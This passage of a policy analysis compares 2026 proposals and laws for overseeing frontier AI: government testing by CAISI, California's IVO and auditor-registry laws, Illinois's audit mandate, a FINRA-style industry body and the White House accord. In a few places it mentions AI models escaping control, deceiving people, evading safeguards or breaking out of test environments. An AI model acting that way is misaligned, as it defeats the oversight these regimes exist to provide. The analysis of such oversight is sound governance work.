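| What happens on failure? | No certificate | No approval | Fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on models in use | CAISI recommends changes, and the developer publishes its response |
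| What happens on delay? | The aircraft waits | The drug waits | Release does not depend on the review | The developer may release the model |

The companies also disagree about state laws. OpenAI wants the federal framework to replace state rules on the same frontier risks. Anthropic would accept that only if the federal law were at least as strong as its own proposal, and only for the functions that the federal law takes over.

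The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thought that OpenAI's plan far exceeded expectations but that much would depend on the details. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's proposal would bring new accusations that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

### The Senate in September 2026

For a few weeks that September, the Senate seemed to be moving toward the stronger design. Negotiators had a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). On September 16, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause, and the Future of Life Institute wrote to Senate leaders that the government, not AI companies, should set binding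 safety standards (ARI, 2026). The groups also wanted mandatory independent audits and opposed trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

By September 29 the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

On the same day, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, tried to pass his own bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which would have made safety reviews of advanced AI mandatory. He asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected, according to Warner's office, as cited by Belmore (2026) in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. The Senate never voted on the bill,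 so the objection shows little about how much support it had. Warner said he would keep pushing for it, but he expected Congress to be away until after the election.

The House was no closer to acting. Also on September 29, Speaker Mike Johnson joined Trump and AI executives at the White House and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

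Warner had introduced a different bill in July, the Secure AI Act. It would require developers to give the government access to covered models before release, but they would not need approval or have to fix what the tests found. The NSA director would send guidance that developers could ignore. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes this as a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime. The bill is close to OpenAI's design, except that an intelligence agency has the central role.

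### Whether an agency could do the testing

The FAA can refuse to certify a weak wing because engineers agree on how to measure its strength. Frontier AI has few such measurements. Khan (2026), at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed OpenAI's blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* in a commentary of the same title. She found that much of what the blueprint's provisions would need in order to work did not yet exist. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. Evaluators have not settled on common methods even for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

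The blueprint also doesn't define "severe risk", a term it uses in its rules on evaluation and whistleblowers. Khan compares this gap to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

A legal duty can come before detailed standards and give people a reason to write them. In 1962, Congress required drug makers to provide substantial evidence of effectiveness, but the FDA did not spell out in its regulations what makes a trial adequate and well controlled until 1970. The FDA had an advantage, however, because medical researchers had been running randomized trials since the 1940s. CAISI would have to help invent the methods of testing for loss of control as well as choose among them.

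Both companies propose to build these methods over time. OpenAI would have CAISI create them with developers, universities and security agencies. Khan accepts that industry must help, because companies have most of the expertise, but she warns that whoever defines the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous. She wants CAISI to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over the text.

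There are also few evaluators. Anthropic concedes that a mature independent field does not exist, and OpenAI would give grants to new assessment organizations. Khan questions whether the government needs a private industry. Federal agencies use private assessors to check cloud-computing services because there are too many services for officials to examine. She counts only about five frontier developers, so government staff could test the models themselves. They might start sooner than private assessors, would not be paid by developers, and could work more easily with classified data. If the number of models grew, she would accept a mixture of public and private assessors.

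Government testing would depend on CAISI, which is still short of staff, money and legal authority. CAISI already tests some models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. The draft Great American AI Act, which three Democrats and three Republicans in the House released together, would give it a basis in statute (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Khan estimates that the draft implies funding of about $100 million a year. She thinks computing power would be a minor cost, because running a model is much cheaper than training one. Hiring is the harder problem, because AI companies can pay far more.

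OpenAI proposes special hiring powers, competitive pay and temporary tours of duty for engineers from industry. These would help fill posts, but some new staff would test models from their former employers or from companies they hoped to join. Khan notes that the blueprint lacks specific safeguards such as recusal rules and cooling-off periods.

CAISI's position within the government also weakened in 2026. Trump's June order gave the NSA director, not CAISI, the power to decide which models are covered. Days later, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, which also cited reports that some officials wanted the traditional security agencies to control this work. Secrecy would particularly damage OpenAI's design, which relies mainly on publicity to put pressure on a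 developer that ignores a warning. A statute could require publication, with exceptions for dangerous details, so that an official could not order an end to it.

To address doubts about capacity, OpenAI proposes building up CAISI first, having its director report to the commerce secretary or another senior official, and making testing mandatory only when the agency is ready. But the blueprint does not say who decides when CAISI is ready, so an administration that disliked the mandate could delay it indefinitely by keeping the agency small. Anthropic's framework avoids this by setting a six-month deadline for outside evaluation, but it risks starting before there are enough competent evaluators.

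Replacing state laws early carries a further danger. Congress can cancel a state law in a day, but a testing agency may take years to build. Khan warns that if Congress canceled state laws before the agency was ready, developers would for a time face neither working state rules nor a working federal test.

The rule for what happens after a missed deadline matters most when the agency is busy. Suppose developers may release a model if its test isn't finished on time, and CAISI can evaluate four models at a time, with each evaluation taking a month. CAISI could then test 48 models a year. If five developers each produce a covered version every month, 12 of the year's 60 models would be released without a finished test. Those 12 may well include the most dangerous ones, since unfamiliar abilities take longer to examine. Developers would also have little reason to support a larger budget for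 CAISI, because a staff shortage wouldn't delay their releases.

Khan would replace automatic permission with a time-limited extension. She sees some value in OpenAI's refusal to put one government censor between a company and the public. But she points out that liability does not undo a biological attack, and that publishing a warning does not prevent the release.

An indefinite wait can also do harm. Amodei writes in his essay that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, and argues that the system will jam if AI produces many more candidates. A frontier model would be obsolete long before a review of that length ended. Even a few months' delay could keep a useful tool from hospitals or network security engineers. An extension with a fixed end would limit the harm, though lawmakers would still have to decide what happens when it runs out.

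A test at release can come too late, because a company may use a powerful model internally for months before it sells access, and the model can escape control or be stolen during that time. The September letter to the Senate cited loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. Both company plans rely mainly on reporting to address this risk. Anthropic's risk reports would cover substantially riskier internal models, and OpenAI would have certified assessors look at internal use. Neither plan would require a company to get permission before running such a model internally. Drug regulation starts earlier, because a company must go to the FDA before it gives an experimental drug to its first volunteer.

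## Private evaluators licensed by the state

A public testing agency would have to compete for experts with AI companies that can pay far more, and revise its tests whenever the technology changed. Some reformers would therefore leave the testing to private organizations under government supervision. The government would decide what results it wants, license organizations that can deliver them, and withdraw the license from any that fail.

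### Regulatory markets and the IVO model

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that the government license private regulators and require companies to buy oversight from them. The private regulators would compete for customers. Hadfield and Clark argue that legislatures and government regulators lack the specialized knowledge to turn public demands into technical rules. Companies have more of that knowledge, but self-regulation does not make them answer to the public.

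Suppose a legislature limits driverless taxis to one serious injury per 100 million miles and lets licensed private regulators choose how to meet that limit. One regulator might put each new model through thousands of simulated crashes. Another might monitor live data from the cars and order repairs when it detects unusual braking. Every taxi company must hire one of the two but can choose which, so both have a reason to find cheaper and better methods. The government compares the injury figures with the limit and revokes the license of a regulator whose clients keep exceeding it.

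The scheme works only if the government requires companies to buy the service, because careless ones would otherwise opt out. The government must also be able to measure the results, or it cannot tell a good private regulator from a lax one.

Fathom, a nonprofit, has promoted a related design in state legislatures, in which the private bodies are called independent verification organizations, or IVOs. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group that supports the idea, describes a division of labor much like Hadfield and Clark's, in which the state sets outcomes such as safety, privacy and accuracy, and accredited experts verify whether AI systems achieve them. But Fathom's version is voluntary. Developers would seek verification to gain some benefit, which in the first California bill was protection from lawsuits.

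In a Senate floor analysis from January 2026, Fathom argues that independent verification organizations (IVOs) can adjust their oversight as technology and risks change, which static regulation can't do. It cites three precedents: the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the cybersecurity frameworks of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the LEED certification for green buildings. None is a market in which state-licensed verifiers compete. The accounting board writes rules and leaves auditing to other firms, NIST is a government agency, and LEED is a single private program. The precedents show that flexible standards can spread without detailed legislation, but not that verifiers stay strict when they compete for clients.

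### What SB 813 provides

California was the first state to enact a version of the IVO model. SB 813 passed the Assembly by 67 votes to 6 and the Senate without opposition on August 30, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9 as chapter 179 of the 2026 statutes, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The final text, which the bill-tracking service GovBuddy reproduces, gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to write the rules for designating IVOs. The agency must publish what applicants have to submit, how it will judge them, and how it will suspend or end a designation. The law sets no date for the first designation, so California may have no IVOs until well into 2028.

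When it writes its criteria, the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system in operation and identify the metrics and methods behind its assessment. It must also consider the applicant's technical staff, its handling of conflicts of interest, and its independence from the company under review. For example, an IVO may not depend on that company for its operations or management. The law sets no minimum for staff size or years of experience and requires no test of skill, so how hard it is to become an IVO will depend on the agency.

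An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but the payment cannot depend on the result, so a developer could not promise a bonus for a favorable assessment. The law does not limit how much of an IVO's income may come from a single developer, although the agency must consider whether financial relationships affect the IVO's judgment.

The grounds for suspension mostly concern the IVO's own conduct. Besides the false statements, conflicts of interest and security lapses already mentioned, the agency must consider failures to follow appropriate standards, poor documentation, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. Harm caused by an AI system that the IVO assessed is not a separate ground. If an IVO approved a model that later helped someone attack a hospital network, the agency would have to show that the approval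 reflected incompetence or another listed failing to suspend it.

Developers have no duty to hire an independent verification organization (IVO). If someone sues over harm from a developer's system, an audit counts only as relevant evidence. Failing to meet a standard under the law does not by itself make the developer liable.

Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature, starting no sooner than a year after its designation. The report must summarize the IVO's standards and methods and disclose relevant changes in its governance or funding, but it need not include what the IVO found in any developer's systems. Unless the agency adds such a requirement, the state could supervise an IVO for years without learning how its clients' models performed. This differs greatly from Hadfield and Clark's design, in which the government judges private regulators by results.

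### What fell away before enactment

The first AI version of SB 813, from March 2025, offered developers a much larger reward. The Attorney General would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", the forerunners of IVOs, to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would be an affirmative defense, which could defeat a lawsuit over the harm. The defense would cover all claims except those of intentional misconduct.

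The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis for the bill's April hearing, called this defense "near total immunity". Its example was a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not successfully sue the company or the software's developer. The analysis argued that the defense would also discourage companies from looking for dangers, because knowing about a problem might later help prove intent.

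The Consumer Attorneys of California argued more narrowly that injured people should not lose their claims if private certifiers set poor standards. The group pointed out that courts already consider whether a defendant followed industry standards, so a developer could use its compliance with good standards as evidence under existing law.

Critics also objected to how the state would choose the certifiers. The Attorney General would have to designate at least one, even if no applicant was good enough, and could not modify an applicant's plan. Each certifier would audit its own independence from the AI industry. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, told the committee that probably only a handful of organizations had the necessary expertise and that it was one of them. A coalition including TechEquity, a nonprofit concerned with technology's effect on working people, doubted that any existing US organization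 except perhaps Fathom could meet the requirements. Fathom was thus both the bill's main advocate and a likely beneficiary of the licensing power, though that doesn't refute its case for the model.

The bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, agreed to weaken the legal protection. Under the amended bill, courts would presume that the developer of a certified system had taken due care, but an injured person could rebut this with evidence. The protection now covered only developers, not the companies that used their systems. The amended bill also required the Attorney General to write conflict-of-interest rules for the certifiers.

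By January 2026 lawmakers had also removed the presumption. They transferred the power of designation from the Attorney General to a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission, according to the successive digests that CalMatters collected. The Senate passed that version 31 to 7.

By June the commission had seven seats. Two would go to AI businesses, one with more than 100 workers and one smaller. The others would go to an academic expert on AI safety, a representative of civil society, a representative of workers, the president of the state accountancy board, and the Attorney General. The last two could send someone in their place.

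The commission would write two tiers of standards. A minimum compliance standard would test whether a system met the requirements of state law, and an advanced safety standard would test whether it substantially exceeded them. Ordinary auditors could assess systems against the minimum standard, while IVOs would specialize in the advanced one. Developers with unusually strong safeguards would have had an official way to prove it.

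The commission led to a new dispute over who would control the standards. Encode, an AI policy group, objected that the governor would make all five appointments, and the bill's author agreed to give one appointment each to the Assembly speaker and the Senate Rules Committee. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that any seven people could understand auditing methods for fields as different as medicine, finance and transportation. It preferred established standards organizations, which bring together thousands of specialists. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded a warning from TechNet, a trade association, that a California definition of "substantially exceeds" would add to a patchwork of state rules.

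In August, lawmakers removed the commission and both tiers. TechNet and the Chamber had complained in 2025 that the bill left the industry out. Under the final law, the agency makes the decisions on standards, but it must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

Consumer advocates had objected to the liability shield, and business groups had objected to the commission. *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, had cautioned lawmakers against creating expectations too early about who certifies a company's good faith. Lawmakers dealt with many of these complaints by deleting the provisions that caused them. The result is a procedure for approving verifiers that gives them no official safety target to apply and offers little legal benefit to the developers that hire them. The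 clause on evidence in court is close to what the consumer lawyers said existing law already allowed.

### The auditor registry

AB 1405, signed on the same day, regulates a wider group of auditors. From 2029, anyone who audits a company's internal controls for compliance with state law on AI must register with the Government Operations Agency. A laboratory that measures how well a model can hack, without assessing compliance with a California law, probably doesn't need to register.

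The formal requirements for auditors to register are light. According to the final text at CalMatters, they must provide contact details, any accreditations, a list of the laws under which they work, a description of up to 500 words, and a standard operating procedure, but they do not have to pass an examination. The agency publishes the information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. California requires this registration but leaves the more demanding approval, IVO designation, optional.

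The law is stricter about how auditors work once they have registered. They cannot audit a system they helped to design or operate. Anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit while employed by the company must wait 12 months before joining the audit team. Individual auditors cannot seek or negotiate a job with the company during the audit.

An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. Under the final law, an auditor could apply for a job there days after finishing a favorable report.

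The auditor gives its report to the company, not to the state or the public. The report must describe any deficiencies, suggest fixes where appropriate, and disclose what the auditor could not examine, so if a system passed an audit with limited access to data, the gaps would at least be recorded. The auditor must keep its supporting records for ten years.

Anyone can report misconduct to the agency, and auditors are barred from punishing employees who do so. If the agency finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the registry after giving notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem. Licensed accountants satisfy many of the law's requirements by following their own profession's rules, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This spares accounting firms a second set of rules, but the two kinds of AI auditor will answer to different authorities.

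Registration fees may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the program. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) cited an agency estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version. If the final program cost the same and 20 auditors split the full cost equally, each would pay $250,000 to $500,000 a year. A global accounting firm could afford that, but a university laboratory might not be able to. The state could avoid the problem by paying part of the cost.

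The registry's importance also depends on audit requirements, and California had enacted none by July 2026. One draft of SB 53, the state's 2025 transparency law for frontier developers, required an annual outside audit, but lawmakers dropped the requirement.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois and in a federal draft

Illinois did the reverse of California, making audits compulsory for the largest frontier developers but creating no system for approving the auditors. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. It is the first state law to require third-party audits of frontier AI developers, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

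The Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from January 1, 2028, or from 90 days after they first meet the law's size threshold, if that is later. The developer chooses the auditor, which must have "demonstrated competence", including experience with technical experts in frontier AI safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. But the audit provisions name no public body that must check the auditor's qualifications in advance, so officials would probably learn that an auditor was weak only after it had been hired.

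The audit covers compliance with the part of the law on safety frameworks. Each developer writes its own framework, which describes how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. The law lists the topics a framework must cover but lets the developer set many of its own limits. A developer could therefore pass the audit by faithfully following a weak framework.

The developer must give the auditor access to the unredacted materials it reasonably needs, but can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on company premises. The developer can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the audit report before sending it to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer also publishes a redacted copy and a summary. DLA Piper found no explicit right for any state body to see the full report. The developer must keep an unredacted copy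 for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years after that, so officials might still obtain one in an investigation. Violations of the law carry penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat offenses.

According to the Assembly committee's summary, the draft Great American AI Act would require large frontier developers to retain a licensed IVO for an audit twice a year. The IVO would check compliance with the act and judge whether the company's safety framework, governance and risk reduction are adequate. CAISI would set the qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs, receive the audit results, and suspend or revoke the licenses of IVOs that broke the rules. It could refer problems to the US Attorney General and would publish periodic summaries of the findings.

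This is the closest of these designs to a regulatory market. Developers could not avoid verification, and the authority that licensed the verifiers would see their work. CAISI could also compare verifiers. If one IVO found serious problems at three of its four clients and another found none among its four, CAISI could ask why. But the draft would give a new job to an agency that already lacks the staff and money to do much testing itself.

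Other states have not gone as far. Virginia enacted SB 384, which directs officials to study whether an IVO framework is feasible and what effect it would have. In its July letter to California lawmakers, TechNet also cited an IVO bill in Ohio, HB 628, and a pilot program in Connecticut's SB 5.

| | Must developers hire an auditor? | Who approves the auditor? | Who receives the findings? | Status |
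|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | The Government Operations Agency designates IVOs | The law does not require IVOs to report findings to the state | Signed September 2026; rules due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No, but only registered auditors may perform covered audits | Auditors register with the same agency | The company | Signed September 2026; registration compulsory from January 2029 |
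| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, annually | The developer chooses, within limits set by the law | The company; the state and the public see redacted reports | Signed July 2026; audits begin in 2028 |
| Virginia SB 384 | No | Officials are to study an IVO system | Not applicable | Enacted |
| Great American AI Act | Yes, twice a year | CAISI licenses IVOs | CAISI, which publishes summaries | Discussion draft of June 2026 |

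### Competition on leniency

The most serious objection to licensed private verifiers is that developers will choose the most lenient one. The Senate Judiciary Committee warned in a 2025 analysis of a "race to the bottom", in which certifiers lower their standards to attract clients. SB 813 and the Illinois law both ban success fees, which removes only the most direct incentive for leniency. A verifier paid the same fee whatever it finds still has a reason to be lenient, because it wants the client to hire it again the next year.

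The pressure is unusually strong in frontier AI because there are so few clients. Khan counts only about five frontier developers, so a verifier that offended one could lose a fifth of its possible market, and the others would notice. Losing one client would hurt an accounting firm with hundreds of clients less. Finance and other industries provide a long record of evidence on how far such pressure changes auditors' judgments.

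Hadfield and Clark propose that the government regulate the private regulators. A private regulator that won business by being lax would miss its targets and lose its license, and with it all its clients. This works best when harm is frequent enough to measure. For driverless taxis, a few months of accident data might be enough to identify a poor regulator.

AI catastrophes would, with luck, be rare. Suppose a strict verifier's clients together have a 1% chance of causing one each year, and a lax verifier's clients have a 4% chance. Over five years, the strict verifier would have a 95% chance of keeping a clean record, and the lax one would have an 82% chance. If the risks are independent, officials would see two clean records about 78% of the time and learn almost nothing about which verifier to trust.

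The government could look for earlier signs of poor evaluation by testing a sample of the models each IVO had approved and counting the flaws it had missed, or by inserting a known weakness into a test system to see which IVOs found it. Either method would require government experts, though fewer than a full testing agency would need. California's law neither forbids nor provides for such checks.

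Official standards would also limit competition on leniency, because a verifier could not win clients by weakening requirements that someone else had set. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised SB 813 on these grounds in July, when the commission was still in the bill. Under the final law, each IVO applicant proposes its own methods, and the agency can reject them. This leaves more room for both new techniques and easy tests.

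Anthropic's framework suggests paying evaluators from government money or a pooled fund so that they do not depend financially on any one developer. It also suggests that lawmakers explore licensing evaluators. These ideas would keep private experts doing the evaluations while making it harder for a developer to punish them for an unwelcome report. None of the enacted laws includes a pooled fund.

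### Reaching unwilling developers

Another weakness of SB 813 is that verification is voluntary, which better verifiers would not fix. A careful company may welcome an outside assessment because it expects to do well, but a company that has cut corners can decline without penalty. If verification remains voluntary, the public may learn more about careful developers than about those that have cut corners.

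Supporters reply that a trusted mark would have commercial value. A hospital choosing between two AI systems might prefer the one an IVO had examined, and a government department might require such an examination. The Judiciary Committee's analysis accepted that trust among customers and procurement officers could be enough of an incentive without immunity from lawsuits. Large developers have also shown some willingness to be audited. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois audit bill, and in December 2026 six companies agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors.

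Neither example shows that every company would seek a voluntary mark. The Illinois audit is compulsory, and the December agreement was reached under political pressure. A mark also loses value if a company can sell a popular product without it. If customers want the strongest model and only one company has it, they may not wait for a certificate.

Another reply is that California's laws prepare the way for later mandates. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that the laws were a "first step" toward a system with more required or expected audits. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". OpenAI said it would prefer federal requirements for independent technical assessments but called the California laws a step in the right direction.

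The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and other business groups had argued against audits partly because the profession had no standards or oversight. If the state creates a pool of credible auditors before it mandates audits, opponents lose that argument. But this order also carries a risk, because the same groups will help shape the criteria in the working groups before a mandate draws public attention.

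The California and Illinois laws could eventually fill each other's gaps. Illinois requires audits but has no list of approved auditors, and California plans to designate verifiers, though developers won't have to use them. A developer could satisfy Illinois by hiring a California IVO with the right experience, although the Illinois audit provisions don't require this. Illinois's audit duty begins on January 1, 2028, which is also California's deadline for its IVO rules, so developers may have to choose their first auditors before California has designated any IVOs.

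## Oversight funded and run by the industry

Private verifiers that compete for clients have an incentive to judge them leniently. A single evaluator that every developer had to use would not have that incentive. Some American industries, including stockbroking, already have a self-regulatory organization of this kind, which the companies fund and a government agency supervises.

Supporters argue that AI companies can afford to fund their own oversight and employ most of the people who understand frontier models. A body outside the civil service could offer salaries closer to those in the industry. It might also replace an outdated test in weeks, while a regulator would need months for public comment.

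Another attraction of industry-run oversight is its distance from politicians. CAISI lost its director in July 2026 after about three months. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic. In September, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) argued for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls.

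### The Hassabis proposal

The best-known plan of this kind is *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published on July 14, 2026. It proposes a US standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. The industry would probably provide most of the funding, because the body would need leading scientists and enough computing power for large-scale tests.

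The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The essay does not specify how many seats each group would have or who would fill them. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis envisions an independent majority that includes winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Industry and government would also have seats.

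The body itself would define "frontier" by choosing a set of benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, and covering only the models that scored above certain thresholds. It would update the benchmarks as models improved. It would cover foreign and open-weight models on the same terms as American closed ones. Benchmarks measure ability more directly than training compute does, but a developer might not know until late in training whether its model was covered.

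At first, developers would voluntarily share frontier models for review "up to 30 days before release". Hassabis sets no minimum, so a company could share its model three days before launch and still comply with the plan. The reviewers would test for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help with national security tests.

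The companies would also help design the early tests. The body would later write its own tests and keep them secret from developers. Hassabis suggests updating the tests about every three months at first.

He writes that once the process had proved "effective and robust", it could quickly become formal, and a frontier model would have to pass before deployment in the United States. The plan would then be a licensing regime. The same body would decide which models needed permission and which received it, and the companies would pay for most of its work.

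Hassabis would let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger were serious enough. Competitors that agree to hold back products normally risk breaking antitrust law, so the body would probably need statutory authority to do this.

### Support and the Treasury plan

The proposal won praise from companies that rarely agree. Kahn lists endorsements from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and from Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and now runs Microsoft AI. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, which does not commit them to taking part. David Sacks, who generally opposes licensing, preferred the proposal to direct government regulation of frontier AI.

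*US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, reports that the administration was considering a similar plan for an independent AI regulator, which would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as FINRA does. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop the plan, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it, but Trump had not yet seen it. The plan would give a larger part in setting safety standards to both Wall Street, which feared AI-assisted cyberattacks, and Silicon Valley, which resented June's improvised restrictions. Bloomberg's sources did not say who would pay for the regulator or what it would test.

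The SEC is an odd supervisor for AI safety, since its job is to protect investors and keep markets fair. Kahn explains the choice by saying that only the SEC has explicit authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organizations. That is too strong, because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises a similar body for electric grid reliability. The SEC's authority concerns securities, so Congress would almost certainly have to extend it before a body under the SEC could block a model.

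No decision on the Treasury plan appears to have become public by early December. The broader idea remained a possibility in October, when Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, might permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. Clayton leads the task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force. He chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he knows FINRA well.

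The task force could approve such a body but could not give it legal power, because the task force itself has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its members and the president's other advisers are also divided. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that Bessent and Wiles had encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael were wary of slowing development. The task force has 120 days to do its work, which should take it into early 2027.

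### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private nonprofit corporation whose powers rest on federal law. In 1938 Congress amended the Securities Exchange Act to let associations of brokers regulate their own members under SEC supervision. FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the main brokers' association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the American public must join, so expulsion usually puts a firm out of business.

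FINRA examines the conduct of its more than 3,000 member firms and can fine, suspend or expel them. The members fund it, mostly through fees that depend on their revenue, number of brokers and trading volume. Public governors, who come from outside the industry, must outnumber industry governors on its board. Some industry seats are reserved for small and medium-sized firms, so the largest banks cannot take them all.

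FINRA must submit most rule changes to the SEC, which publishes them for comment and then approves or rejects them. The SEC can also rewrite or delete a FINRA rule on its own initiative. Brokers can appeal a FINRA punishment to the SEC and then to a federal court.

This supervision would be hard to combine with the speed that Hassabis wants. He would update the tests about every three months, but the SEC can take up to 240 days to decide on a disputed rule. An AI body could avoid this delay if its tests did not count as rules. However, the tests would decide which models reached the market, so the government would not be supervising the body's most important decisions.

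Courts may also limit what a private body can do alone. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that the Constitution does not let a private organization put a firm out of business without government review. A developer whose model failed a compulsory test could make a similar argument. The government would therefore need officials who could understand the result and review it quickly, so industry expertise could not fully replace public expertise.

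### Whether FINRA is too lenient

FINRA's critics say it favors the large firms that provide much of its funding. Sen. Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of putting brokerage firms ahead of individual investors, and whistleblowers have said it did little about problem brokers at major firms such as JPMorgan Chase. Brad Bennett, who once ran its enforcement department, said its fines are too low and that some larger firms find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply.

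Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which studied FINRA's use of a new power to label high-risk firms "restricted". FINRA did not apply the label to any firm in the first year, although SLCG found at least 13 that seemed to deserve it. SLCG advises law firms in securities litigation, so it has an interest in finding fault with brokers, but it based its count on public records of complaints and regulatory actions.

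FINRA can point to its public majority, the SEC's power to overrule it, and some large penalties. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, roughly 4% of Robinhood's revenue that year, for misleading customers and for other failures. It was FINRA's largest penalty up to then. The case shows that FINRA will punish a well-known firm, but it doesn't show whether paying fines costs less than obeying the rules, which is the issue in Bennett's complaint.

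These criticisms suggest that a public majority on the board is not enough to end complaints of favoritism, but they don't show that a government agency would have done better with the same firms.

An AI version of FINRA would start from a weaker position. FINRA has 3,000 members and can lose one without much damage, and a broker that resents an investigation cannot simply leave. If membership in an AI body were voluntary and five frontier developers split its cost equally, one that disliked a finding could withdraw and take a fifth of the budget with it.

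### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the administration settled on a much looser form of self-regulation. Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

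- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training as well as in use. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into outside systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the other three groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

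The accord covers training, so it applies to unreleased models, which a test just before launch would miss. But it creates no legal duties. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding". Dario Amodei of Anthropic said it was only "a start". The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of later laws or regulations.

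The accord also lacks most of what makes FINRA a regulator. The companies have no common staff or budget for enforcement, and no outsider can punish a signatory or stop a release. Until the companies agree on common standards, each company's auditor will check controls that the company designed itself.

Some officials believe securities law will put the missing pressure on companies. Curi reported that Scott Kupor, one of the task force's leaders, and others think outside audits and reports to the board have legal consequences that rival traditional oversight. For example, an auditor might tell a company's directors that a model can escape its test environment, and the company might then assure investors that its models are secure. If the share price collapsed after an accident, investors could sue and use the auditor's report as evidence.

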